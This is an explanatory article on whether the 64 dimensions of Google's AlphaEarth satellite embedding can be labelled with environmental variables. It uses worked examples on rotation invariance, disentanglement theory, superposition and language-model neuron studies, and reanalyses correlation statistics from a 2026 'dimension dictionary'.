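# Interpreting embedding dimensions: how environmental variables are spread across axes, and what a dimension's label can mean

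## What is an embedding dimension, and what does a label claim about it?

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes to represent an input, such as a word, a photograph or a patch of land. Similar inputs get similar lists, so a user can compare, sort or map inputs using only the numbers. Each position in the list is a dimension, or axis, of the embedding. Nobody chooses a dimension's meaning before training, and even the model's builders may not know what a given dimension tracks. Researchers have tried to interpret dimensions by finding a variable, such as temperature or rainfall, that rises and falls with a dimension's values, and using that variable as the dimension's label.

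### The AlphaEarth embedding

Several 2026 studies examine the dimensions of AlphaEarth Foundations, a model from Google and Google DeepMind that Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues described in *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025). The model turns a year of satellite observations of a 10-by-10-metre square of ground into 64 numbers. Google has run it over the world's land and shallow waters for every calendar year from 2017 to 2024 and distributes the results as the Satellite Embedding dataset. The dataset has more than 1.4 trillion embeddings per year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in unprecedented detail* (2025).

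The dataset has 64 bands, named A00 to A63, one for each dimension. Every value lies between −1 and 1 and takes up one byte, so 64 bytes describe one square for one year. The 64 values form a vector of length 1, meaning their squares add up to 1, so each embedding is a point on the surface of a sphere in 64-dimensional space. A large value in one band therefore limits how large the others can be. If all 64 had the same absolute value, it would be 0.125.

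Brown and colleagues gave the model satellite images as inputs: optical images from Sentinel-2, radar from Sentinel-1, and optical and thermal images from Landsat 8 and 9. The training targets, which the model had to reproduce from the embedding, also included a second kind of radar, laser measurements of vegetation height, ground elevation, monthly air temperature, dew point, precipitation and air pressure from a climate dataset, gravity measurements that track stored water, and a land-cover map of the United States. Training also used text from Wikipedia and names from species records. The training set held 8,412,511 image sequences with about 3.05 billion frames, from some 5.1 million sites that cover roughly 1.1% of the Earth's land. The released embeddings come from a slightly later version of the model. Google says it expanded the training set for that version to over 10.1 million sequences,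 largely with samples from Antarctica, and added a map of American crops to the targets.

The model was trained to predict temperature and precipitation but never received them as inputs. It also received no coordinates, so it had to predict a place's climate from how the place looks through the year. The 64 numbers therefore very likely hold information about temperature, but how that information is spread across the axes is an open question.

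Most users don't need to know what a single embedding dimension means. Google's *Introduction to the Satellite Embedding Dataset* lists classification, regression, change detection and similarity search as uses. Someone with a few hundred field records of crop types can fit a simple classifier to the 64 numbers at those points, then map crops across a whole region. Brown and colleagues tested the embedding on 15 such tasks, including crop types in Ethiopia, tree genera in the United States and water loss from land to air, and found errors about 24% lower on average than with the next-best method. In Brazil, the mapping network MapBiomas has been testing the dataset for detecting changes in farming and ecosystems. These uses all take the 64 numbers, or bands, together, and Google advises against interpreting them one at a time. Its catalogue entry describes the bands as "not independently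 interpretable", and its tutorial says they have "no independent meaning". Labelling a single band goes against that advice, and whether the advice is right depends on what the label claims.

### Axes and directions: a small example

Suppose that two dimensions of a longer embedding, X and Y, take the following values at four places.

| Place | X | Y | Temperature (°C) | Yearly rainfall (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
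| Cold and dry | −0.3 | −0.1 | 5 | 400 |
| Cold and wet | −0.1 | −0.3 | 5 | 800 |
| Warm and dry | 0.1 | 0.3 | 15 | 400 |
| Warm and wet | 0.3 | 0.1 | 15 | 800 |

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their own means. X and Y both have a mean of zero, and their product is 0.03 at every place, so their covariance is 0.03. Covariance depends on the units. Dividing it by the two standard deviations removes them and gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and comes to 0.6 for X and Y. (Many of the AlphaEarth studies use Spearman's ρ, a correlation computed on ranks instead of raw values, which also picks up relationships that are steady but not straight.)

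X and Y both have a correlation of 0.89 with temperature, but X's correlation with rainfall is 0.45 and Y's is −0.45. Naming each dimension after its strongest correlate would give two temperature dimensions and no rainfall dimension. Yet the two dimensions together fully encode rainfall, since X − Y is −0.2 at the dry places and 0.2 at the wet ones, whatever the temperature. X + Y follows temperature exactly and does not vary with rainfall.

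A direction is any weighted combination of dimensions, such as X + Y or X − Y. An axis is a direction with only one nonzero weight. In the example, each concept has a clean direction but no axis of its own. This is called a distributed encoding, because several dimensions together carry each concept and each dimension carries parts of several concepts.

Principal component analysis finds directions in the data without using temperature or rain. The first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those before it. Here the first component gives X and Y equal weights, called loadings, of 0.71 and accounts for 80% of the variance. The second has loadings of 0.71 and −0.71 and accounts for the other 20%. The first component coincides with temperature because temperature drives most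 of the variation in X and Y. The method doesn't guarantee such a match, and in real data a component can easily blend several variables.

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a known variable from the embedding. For the four places, the linear probe "temperature = 10 + 12.5 × (X + Y)" is exact. The best linear prediction from X alone is 10 + 20 × X, which gives 4, 8, 12 and 16 degrees where the true values are 5, 5, 15 and 15. The usual score for a probe is R², which is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the mean. The probe on both dimensions has an R² of 1, and the one on X has 1 − 20/100 = 0.8. For a straight-line fit with a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation that looks high can leave much of the variation unexplained. On places not used in the fitting, R² can be negative,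 which means the predictions are worse than guessing the mean every time. Most of the older methods that Brown and colleagues compared with AlphaEarth had a negative R² when predicting water loss from land to air.

### The case of A59

In *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026) studied 12.1 million AlphaEarth embeddings from the contiguous United States, taken at points about 2.75 km apart from 2017 to 2023. They listed the dimensions that matter most in each of six regions. They call those for the Great Plains (A59, A15 and A27) temperature dimensions and those for the Pacific Northwest (A48, A18 and A11) vegetation dimensions.

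Rahman and colleagues caution that calling A59 a temperature dimension does not mean that "A59 alone encodes temperature in a ...". A representation is disentangled when each of its axes varies with one concept and no other, and they do not think AlphaEarth's axes behave like that. In their view, no single dimension is a clean proxy for temperature. The physical signal lies in the relationships among groups of dimensions, and those relationships vary across the country.

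The label for A59 combines a nationwide correlation with a finding about local variance. The correlation comes from Rahman (2026), *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, which compared each dimension with 26 environmental variables and listed the variable most strongly associated with each in a "dimension dictionary". The variance finding is that, around points in the Great Plains, the principal components that explain the most local variation have high loadings on A59. Neither finding measures how closely A59 follows temperature within the Great Plains.

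The national correlation cannot be very strong either. A59 is missing from Rahman's ranking of the 20 dimensions with the highest correlations, and the last dimension in that ranking has a ρ of 0.59. A59's best correlation with any of the 26 variables is therefore at most 0.59, which would explain about a third of the variance in ranks. A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predicted mean air temperature from all 64 dimensions with an R² of 0.97.

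### Four claims in one label

The phrase "temperature dimension" can carry at least four claims, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is association, which means that the dimension and the concept vary together over some set of places. A correlation of either sign is enough to establish it. A50 has a ρ of −0.70 with mean air temperature, so low values go with warm places, and it is as good a candidate for the label as a dimension with +0.70 would be. The size of the correlation matters, but its statistical significance helps little, because with Rahman's million samples every nonzero correlation passed the usual tests.

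Selectivity is the claim that the dimension responds to little else. The obvious check is to look at the other correlations. A57, which the dictionary assigns to precipitation with a ρ of 0.78, also has 0.76 with leaf area, 0.74 with dew point and −0.70 with elevation. That looks like a plain failure, but the numbers alone do not settle it, because the variables are entangled in the world as well. Wet places grow more leaves, so even a perfect rainfall axis would show a correlation with leaf area. One would have to compare places with the same rainfall and different leaf area, and see whether A57 still moves. (In the example of the four places this problem does not arise: temperature and rainfall are uncorrelated there, so the 0.45 between X and rainfall is a real failure of selectivity.)

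A dimension can also indicate different things at its low and high ends. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, studied AlphaEarth alongside Tessera, a similar product with 128 numbers per square. On one tile of Iowa farmland, dimension 47 of Tessera separates crops well. Of the 2% of pixels with the lowest values, 93% are corn, and of the 2% with the highest values, 68% are developed land. The label "corn dimension" would fairly describe the low end but mislead readers about the high end, where values mostly indicate buildings and roads, not just the absence of corn.

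A dimension is sufficient for a concept if it carries most of what the whole embedding contains about that concept. The test compares the dimension alone with a probe on all dimensions. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026) allows this comparison for several satellite measurements. For Landsat NDVI, an index of how green the vegetation is, the best single dimension is A49, with a ρ of 0.73, while a linear probe on the whole embedding reaches an R² of 0.91 on held-out data. Squaring ρ gives 0.53 to compare with 0.91. The comparison is rough because ρ is computed on ranks, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. The gap is wider still for A50 and air temperature, at 0.49 against 0.97. The paper concludes that physical information is strongly recoverable from the embedding. Its results support this for the embedding as a whole, but much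 less for A49 alone.

A dimension can be selective without being sufficient, or the reverse. It might respond only to temperature, but so noisily that most of the temperature information is in other dimensions. Or it might carry nearly all the temperature information and also a good deal about soil.

The last claim is constancy, which means that the other claims hold everywhere. A correlation over a whole country mixes differences between regions with differences inside them. A dimension could correlate strongly with temperature because it separates Florida from Montana very well, yet follow something else entirely within Kansas. Rahman and colleagues offer indirect evidence that this may be a real problem. They trained temperature probes on small neighbourhoods and on the whole country, then compared the probes' directions using a similarity that equals 1 for identical directions and averages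 about 0.10 for random ones. The similarity was 0.21. If one axis carried temperature everywhere, the probes should have pointed along it in most places and the similarity should have been much higher, though a probe fitted to 100 neighbouring points can only estimate its direction roughly.

A disentangled proxy for temperature would meet all four claims, so its value at any location could stand in for a thermometer reading. Google's statement that single bands have no independent meaning is a reasonable warning against treating a band as such a proxy. It is too strong if it means that bands have no association with environmental variables, given correlations of 0.7 and more. The caveat about A59 is between these two positions because it includes only the claim of association and leaves out the other three.

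Which of these properties matter depends on how the label is used. Association is enough for a researcher who wants a shortlist of bands to look at first. Rahman's study, however, gives its labels to a language model that answers questions about places, with the instruction that higher values of A57 "indicate wetter climates". For that instruction to be reliable at any given place, A57 must also be selective and constant.

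## Why does training rarely give a concept its own axis?

Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce a loss, a measure of how badly the model does its training tasks. A concept is likely to end up on its own axis only if this lowers the loss or if something else in the training procedure favours it. AlphaEarth's loss can be equally low whether temperature lies on one axis or is spread over all 64.

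### Rotating the embedding

A rotation turns all the embeddings together about the origin without changing any length or angle. It replaces each embedding u with Ru, where R is a matrix for which RᵀR is the identity. The dot product of two embeddings, which is the sum of the products of their values in each dimension, stays the same because (Ru)·(Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u·v. Distances also stay the same, since |u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2u·v.

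In the earlier example of four places, the cold, dry place had the values (−0.3, −0.1) and the warm, dry place had (0.1, 0.3), so their dot product is −0.06. If we replace X and Y with (X + Y)/√2 and (Y − X)/√2, the two places become (−0.28, 0.14) and (0.28, 0.14), and their dot product is still −0.06. But the first axis now represents temperature and the second represents rainfall. A loss that uses only dot products and distances has the same value for both versions, so it cannot favour the one that gives each variable its own axis.

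In contrastive learning, a model receives pairs of similar inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, and learns to give them similar embeddings while keeping those of randomly chosen inputs apart. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) analyses a widely used contrastive loss in which the embeddings appear only in dot products. It proves that, with very many random inputs for comparison, this loss rewards placing similar inputs close together and spreading all the embeddings evenly over the sphere. An evenly covered sphere looks the same from every direction, so it has no special axes.

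With other losses, the embedding passes through further layers, which can compensate for a change of axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain that, in general, multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix M and the next layer's weights by M⁻¹ changes every dimension but leaves the model's outputs identical. They call the axes of such a space a non-privileged basis and give word embeddings as an example. In their view, studying the individual dimensions of a word embedding makes no sense, though other directions may well be meaningful.

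### AlphaEarth's training objectives

AlphaEarth's loss is a weighted sum of four terms. Brown and colleagues gave reconstruction a weight of 1, batch uniformity 0.05, consistency 0.02 and text alignment 0.001. The model also adds noise to the embeddings during training.

**Batch uniformity** spreads the embeddings over the sphere. Training handles many examples at a time, in batches. This term pairs each embedding with another from the same batch and penalises the absolute value of their dot product, because random points on a sphere are at right angles on average. Rotation leaves it unchanged. (Brown and colleagues write of "rotating" the embeddings here, but they mean shifting them along the batch to form the pairs. Their printed formula has 64 terms, which could suggest a sum over the dimensions, and such a sum would depend on the axes. Their text and diagram, however, describe dot products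 between whole embeddings.)

**The noisy bottleneck** limits how much detail an embedding can carry. The decoders, small networks that predict the training targets, receive a random point near the embedding instead of the embedding itself. This point is drawn from a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a round bell curve on a sphere. Its density at x is proportional to exp(κ μ·x), where μ is the embedding and κ sets how tightly the points cluster around it. Brown and colleagues fixed κ at 8,000, which in 64 dimensions moves a point by about 5 degrees. Because the density depends on x only through the dot product μ·x, the noise is equally strong in every direction around the embedding.

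The **consistency** loss makes the embedding less sensitive to missing images. A teacher copy of the model receives all the images of a place, while a student copy receives only some. The loss is (1 − μ·μₛ)/2, where μ is the teacher's embedding and μₛ is the student's. The copies share their weights, so any rotation applies to both embeddings and the loss does not change.

**Reconstruction** is different because the decoders must change with the embedding to keep the predictions accurate. Each decoder first multiplies the embedding u by a weight matrix W. If a rotation R changes the embedding to Ru and the weights become WRᵀ, the product is still WRᵀRu = Wu. Training adjusts the decoders along with the rest of the model, and each data source's decoder can be adjusted this way, so the rotated version can predict just as well.

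This also explains why climate targets do not create a temperature axis. The climate decoder receives all 64 numbers, so training favors embeddings from which it can recover temperature, regardless of which axes carry that information. If the temperature decoder received only A00, training would push temperature onto A00.

**Text alignment** compares a place's embedding with that of a matching text. A language model with fixed weights turns the text into numbers, and a small trainable network converts them into 64 values. The loss is lower when matching pairs of place and text have higher dot products than mismatched pairs. Rotating only the place embeddings would change the loss, but the trainable network can rotate the text embeddings the same way, which keeps the loss unchanged.

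The whole loss therefore has the same value for a huge number of models that differ only in their axes. The random starting weights and details of the training procedure determine which of these models a run produces. A second run could easily divide temperature among the dimensions differently, and A59 in one run may be unrelated to A59 in another. We should not expect labels for the released dimensions to hold for a retrained version of AlphaEarth.

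### Pure axes and uncorrelated axes

Temperature and rainfall were uncorrelated in the four-place example, but real environmental variables rarely are, and this creates a second difficulty. Suppose temperature T and moisture M each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. One could describe each place by T and M, or by the mixtures (T + M)/√2 and (T − M)/√2.

| Axis | Variance | Correlation with T | Correlation with M |
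|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| M | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (T + M)/√2 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| (T − M)/√2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The covariance of the two mixtures is half the difference between the variances of T and M, which is zero. The mixtures contain the same information as T and M but are uncorrelated, whereas T and M are correlated. Two embedding dimensions can therefore be uncorrelated without standing for separate concepts. Principal component analysis would produce the mixtures here, since (T + M)/√2 is the direction of greatest variance.

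The axis (T + M)/√2 has the same correlation, 0.87, with temperature and moisture. Either correlation looks strong enough to justify a label, so the choice between them would be close to random, depending on which was slightly higher in the sample.

An even spread over the sphere makes it harder to give correlated concepts their own axes. If the embeddings vary equally in all directions, the correlation between values along two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. T and M have a correlation of 0.5, so directions that follow them exactly would be 60 degrees apart. Any two axes are 90 degrees apart, so at most one of the variables could have an exact axis. The batch uniformity term pushes AlphaEarth's embeddings towards this even spread, though they may not reach it.

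### Disentanglement without labels

Some researchers have tried to train models to separate concepts without being told what the concepts are, mostly with variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE compresses an input into a few noisy numbers, called latents, and learns to rebuild the input from them. Several variants add a penalty that makes the latents statistically independent, in the hope that each will follow one factor behind the data, such as an object's size or colour.

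Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unsupervised learning cannot separate the independent factors behind data without further assumptions. If two or more independent factors z generate the data, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every part of f(z) depends on every part of z. If the factors follow identical bell curves, a rotation that mixes all the factors is such a function. For other distributions, one can convert each factor to a bell curve, rotate, and convert back.

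The original factors and the scrambled ones explain the data equally well, so no method can identify the real set from the data alone. A representation that separates one set must mix the other. Under the theorem, disentanglement may still be possible in practice, but only with assumptions about both the model and the data, which researchers call inductive biases.

Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven image datasets and 50 random starts for each setting. The random start and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without knowing the true factors. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to label dimensions, because even methods designed to give each factor its own axis did not do so reliably.

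These experiments used factors that vary independently, which makes the task easier than with real landscapes. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, repeated this kind of test with correlated factors, training 4,260 models. They give the example of foot length and body height, which are separate properties. A model trained mostly on tall people with large feet and short people with small feet may encode a single factor for overall size.

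Träuble and colleagues correlated object size with viewing angle in a dataset of artificial scenes. When the correlation was strong, the models typically used two latents that each encoded both factors. One latent followed the main line of the correlation and the other followed deviations from it, much like (T + M)/√2 and (T − M)/√2. On a measure of how hard each pair of factors was to separate, size and angle had a mean score of 0.38 at the strongest correlation and 0.08 with no correlation, while a typical pair of uncorrelated factors scored about 0.09. The effect was weaker in two other datasets, where the correlated pair scored 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16.

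They also proved that, under some technical conditions, a VAE with independent latents can fit correlated data perfectly only if its latents mix the factors. For example, a model with separate, independent latents for foot length and height would generate far too many short people with large feet. Better training would not separate the factors, because the best-fitting model mixes them.

Elevation, temperature and rainfall pose the same problem, since high places are colder and mountains often get more rain than nearby plains. AlphaEarth is not a VAE with independent latents, so the proof does not apply to it directly. The experiments still make it likely that a model trained on landscapes would encode common combinations, such as "high, cold and wet", instead of the separate variables a climatologist would name.

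The two mixed latents still contained the information about size and angle. With 100 labelled examples, a linear regression on these latents lowered the score for size and angle from 0.38 to 0.17, and from 0.26 to 0.10 when the correlation was weaker.

Träuble and colleagues got even better results by giving the models pairs of images that differed in only one factor, without saying which. The latents then often lined up almost perfectly with the true factors. AlphaEarth's training also uses pairs, but its teacher and student receive images of the same place over the same period, and their inputs differ only in which images are missing. This helps the model ignore gaps in the data, but no pair varies rainfall while temperature and elevation stay fixed.

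### More concepts than dimensions

Rotation mixes axes even when there are enough of them for every concept. When there are more concepts than dimensions, they can't each have their own axis. A 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these to store additional concepts, which is called superposition. This causes interference, meaning that a reading along one concept's direction also picks up a little of the others.

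Elhage and colleagues showed with very small networks that training can fit more features than dimensions when the features are rare. One network had to store five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When all the features were usually present, the network gave each of the two most important features its own axis-like direction and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and the ReLU removes some of the interference that remains.

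A single dimension can hold two rare features if one takes the positive side and the other the negative side. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that as the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers both with an R² approaching 1, while the best linear decoder reaches only 0.5. Dimension 47 of the Tessera embedding looks somewhat similar, with corn at its low end and developed land at its high end. Corn and buildings hardly ever occupy the same 10-metre square, so they can share an axis with little interference.

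Superposition depends on features being rare, so it explains some labels better than others. Glaciers, mangroves and oil palms are absent from most of the Earth's land, so they could share directions with little interference. Temperature has a value everywhere and would interfere with anything stored in a similar direction. Rotation and correlation with other variables seem more likely causes of mixed axes for temperature.

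Whether a concept can be given its own axis depends on why it lacks one. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation alone can make neurons respond to several features, even though the features' directions remain at right angles. Reversing that rotation would give each feature its own axis. Under superposition no rotation can do this, because there are more features than axes, so researchers instead use tools such as sparse autoencoders to look for a larger set of features.

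### What could favour particular axes?

The rotation argument fails wherever a model treats each coordinate separately. A ReLU, for example, sets negative coordinates to zero, so it turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating the point by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), applying the ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Because rotating first changes the result, the axes of a layer with a ReLU differ from other directions. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Features are more likely to line up with these axes, though they may still not.

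AlphaEarth's embedding lacks this particular incentive. The model scales its output to length 1, which treats all directions alike. The decoders first take weighted sums of the embedding's values, and apply nonlinear functions only to the resulting hidden values.

The optimiser is a more plausible source of special axes. Brown and colleagues used Adam, which adjusts each weight's step size according to that weight's recent gradients. Rotating the embedding mixes the weights that produce it, so Adam would take different steps in the rotated model even though the loss is the same. Training could therefore drift towards some axes that the loss does not favour. The strength of any such drift in AlphaEarth is unknown, and it would not necessarily produce axes that people can name.

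Quantisation, the rounding of values to save space, also acts on each coordinate separately, so using it during training might favour axes that lose as little information as possible. AlphaEarth's values were rounded after training, so the rounding could not have influenced its axes. For the released dataset, Brown and colleagues took the square root of each value's size, kept the sign, multiplied by 127.5 and rounded to a whole number.

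Most VAEs set a separate noise level for each latent, so the noise favours certain axes. Träuble and colleagues cite a 2019 theoretical result by Rolinek and others that this noise pushes the latents, at least locally, towards the directions that principal component analysis would find. AlphaEarth's noise is equally strong in all directions, so it has no such effect.

Tessera's training does depend on the choice of axes. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how the model receives two random selections of cloud-free dates for the same pixel. It learns to give both the same embedding while keeping the embedding's dimensions uncorrelated. The requirement that dimensions be uncorrelated rules out many sets of axes, but it does not favour the pure ones. In the example of T and M, training would penalise the pure axes, which have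 a correlation of 0.5, but not the mixtures.

Benson and colleagues also tested how many of 20 groups of land classes, such as water and cropland, each AlphaEarth dimension can distinguish. The median dimension passed a modest threshold for separating members from non-members for 12 of them. Some of this overlap reflects real links between kinds of land, but 12 groups is far from one concept per axis, so if anything in training favoured particular axes, it did not make them selective.

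### Readable neurons in language models

Recent work on neurons, the hidden units inside a language model's layers, has revived the idea that single coordinates can be meaningful. For years, many researchers thought that most of these neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, and that superposition was the cause.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes both points. He looks at each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling them its two poles. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better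 tools and newer models.

Cammarata also argues that much of what looked like random mixing is a neuron's original concept branching out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final inputs might well call the neuron polysemantic. He blames problems with the architecture for the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, an older image model that supplied some of the best-known examples. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

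He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether one includes weak activations. Deciding what counts as one job also affects labels for embedding dimensions. For example, "vegetation" can describe a dimension that seems to mix forest, pasture and crops.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of a Gospel. The two inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.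 A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this finding doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning.

Other studies measured how many neurons a model needs at any moment. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a newer Qwen model at each step, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

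The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A full account of any one step can therefore get longer even as the share of neurons involved shrinks. This qualifies the claim that large models are simple to read, though it does not show that their individual neurons lack clear meanings.

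Even if most hidden neurons are readable, this does not show that A00–A63 are. In these studies, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the network computes. Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's activation as its value after that function. AlphaEarth's decoders apply no such function to the 64 dimensions before taking their first weighted sums.

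Neurons and embedding dimensions also differ in how they carry information. A language model passes a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to this list. When the activation is close to zero, the neuron contributes almost nothing, so it can specialise in something rare. An embedding has to describe every place on Earth with the same 64 numbers, and describing most places will take most of them.

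AlphaEarth's embedding is more like the residual stream than like the neurons. Many neurons add to the residual stream, and later layers take input from it through weight matrices. Elhage and colleagues list it with word embeddings as an example of a non-privileged basis. AlphaEarth's encoder also has hidden neurons, and some of them may well respond to snow or irrigated fields, but Google's dataset contains only the encoder's 64 output values, not the activations of those neurons.

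### How well could an arbitrary axis match a concept?

Some of AlphaEarth's axes correlate strongly with environmental variables, such as A57 with precipitation at 0.78. Arbitrary axes would be unlikely to match a concept this closely if the data varied equally in all 64 dimensions. With randomly oriented axes, even a concept that the embedding encoded perfectly along some direction would have a correlation of about 0.13 in absolute value with a typical axis, and about 0.3 with the best of the 64.

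Suppose instead that the data vary in only ten directions, with the 64 axes at random angles to them. A typical axis would then have a correlation of about 0.3, and the best one about 0.7. Comparing every axis with 26 environmental variables, as Rahman did, gives more chances for a high value, and because the variables are correlated with each other, one axis can match several of them. So a correlation of 0.78 would be strong evidence of a special axis if the embedding used all 64 dimensions equally, but only weak evidence if it used about ten.

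## How well do single dimensions match environmental variables?

The dimension dictionary comes from *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, which uses the same 12.1 million embeddings as the later study by Rahman and colleagues. The 26 environmental variables come from satellite products, climate datasets, elevation data and soil maps. They describe temperature, rain and water, vegetation, terrain, soil, and signs of settlement such as night lights and population density.

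### How Rahman made the dictionary

Rahman linked dimensions to variables in three ways. The simplest was to compute Spearman's ρ between each dimension and each variable (64 × 26 = 1,664 pairs), considering each dimension on its own.

The second method starts with random forests that predict the variables from all 64 dimensions. Rahman then measured each dimension's permutation importance, which is how much accuracy drops when only that dimension's values are shuffled among the places.

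The third method trains a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict all 26 variables at once. The link between a dimension and a variable is the gradient, or how much the predicted variable changes when the dimension changes slightly.

Each method assigns one main variable to every dimension, and the dictionary stores the results of all three. It includes an interpretation only for the 34 of 64 dimensions whose strongest correlation is above 0.5 in absolute value. A threshold of 0.3 would include 62 dimensions, and 0.7 would include six. The 0.5 threshold is lenient, because a dimension can pass it while sharing only a quarter of its variance in ranks with the variable it is named after.

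### One dimension compared with all 64

The table shows six of the strongest matches. The last column gives the R² of a random forest that uses the whole embedding, tested on data left out of training.

| Dimension | Variable | ρ | ρ² | R² from all 64 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A57 | Annual precipitation | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| A40 | Daytime surface temperature | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| A26 | Tree cover | −0.74 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
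| A00 | Evapotranspiration | −0.74 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| A48 | EVI (a greenness index) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| A50 | Mean air temperature | −0.70 | 0.49 | 0.97 |

Again, ρ² and R² are only roughly comparable, partly because a forest can fit curved relationships. If A57 rose with rainfall up to a point and then fell, ρ would understate how well A57 predicts rainfall. It would be fairer to train the same kind of forest on A57 alone and test it on the same places.

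Even so, the gaps between single dimensions and the full embedding are large for most of these variables. The gap is smaller for precipitation, where A57 scores 0.61 and the full embedding scores 0.83, but with the transformer the full embedding reaches 0.92. Compared with that result, A57 leaves about five times as much variation unexplained.

The transformer predicted all 26 variables better than the forests did, with the largest gains for precipitation. For the wettest month's rainfall, R² rose from 0.63 to 0.78. One possible reason is that each split in a decision tree tests a single dimension. A tree therefore needs many splits to approximate a weighted sum of several dimensions, which a transformer can compute directly. This would fit rainfall being encoded across several dimensions, but the transformer may instead be a stronger model in general, or benefit from learning all the variables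 together.

Some variables are hard to predict even from the full embedding. The forests reached an R² of 0.58 for night lights, 0.56 for population density, 0.30 for the direction a slope faces and 0.15 for flow accumulation, which measures how much land drains through a point. The forests predicted 12 variables with an R² above 0.9 and the transformer predicted 14, so both numbers appear in accounts of this work.

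A57's label also fits loosely, because the dimension follows leaf area, dew point and elevation almost as closely as precipitation. Rahman attributes this to the way mountains, rain, temperature and plant growth affect one another. But A57 might just as well follow a broad contrast between the low, humid, leafy East and the high, dry West, which includes rainfall. In the random forests that predict the two greenness indices, NDVI and EVI, A57 was the most important dimension and A48, which has the vegetation label, came second.

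Rahman and colleagues later called this kind of dimension-by-dimension analysis "a necessary first step" and then studied the geometry of the whole embedding.

### The best of 26 correlated variables

The dictionary labels each dimension with whichever of 26 variables correlates with it most strongly. Choosing the label this way affects both how high that correlation is and how much the label means.

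The effect of choosing the highest of many correlations is easiest to see with axes that have no special meaning. In the earlier case of data that vary in only ten directions, a randomly oriented axis typically had a correlation of about 0.3 with a perfectly encoded variable. If 26 variables each followed their own random direction, the highest of the axis's 26 correlations would typically be about 0.66. This increase comes only from comparing the axis with more variables.

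Many of Rahman's 26 variables measure nearly the same thing, so they give an axis fewer than 26 independent chances of a high correlation. If they amount to six unrelated concepts, roughly the number of themes Rahman sorts them into, the best correlation for a random axis would typically be about 0.5. Among 64 such axes, one would expect about 60 to have a best correlation above 0.3 (Rahman reports 62), about 34 above 0.5 (Rahman reports 34) and about six above 0.7 (Rahman reports six).

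The close match is partly luck, since ten directions and six concepts are only plausible guesses, and other guesses would give other counts. But it does show that randomly oriented axes could produce these counts, so the counts alone are not evidence that training aligned the axes with environmental concepts.

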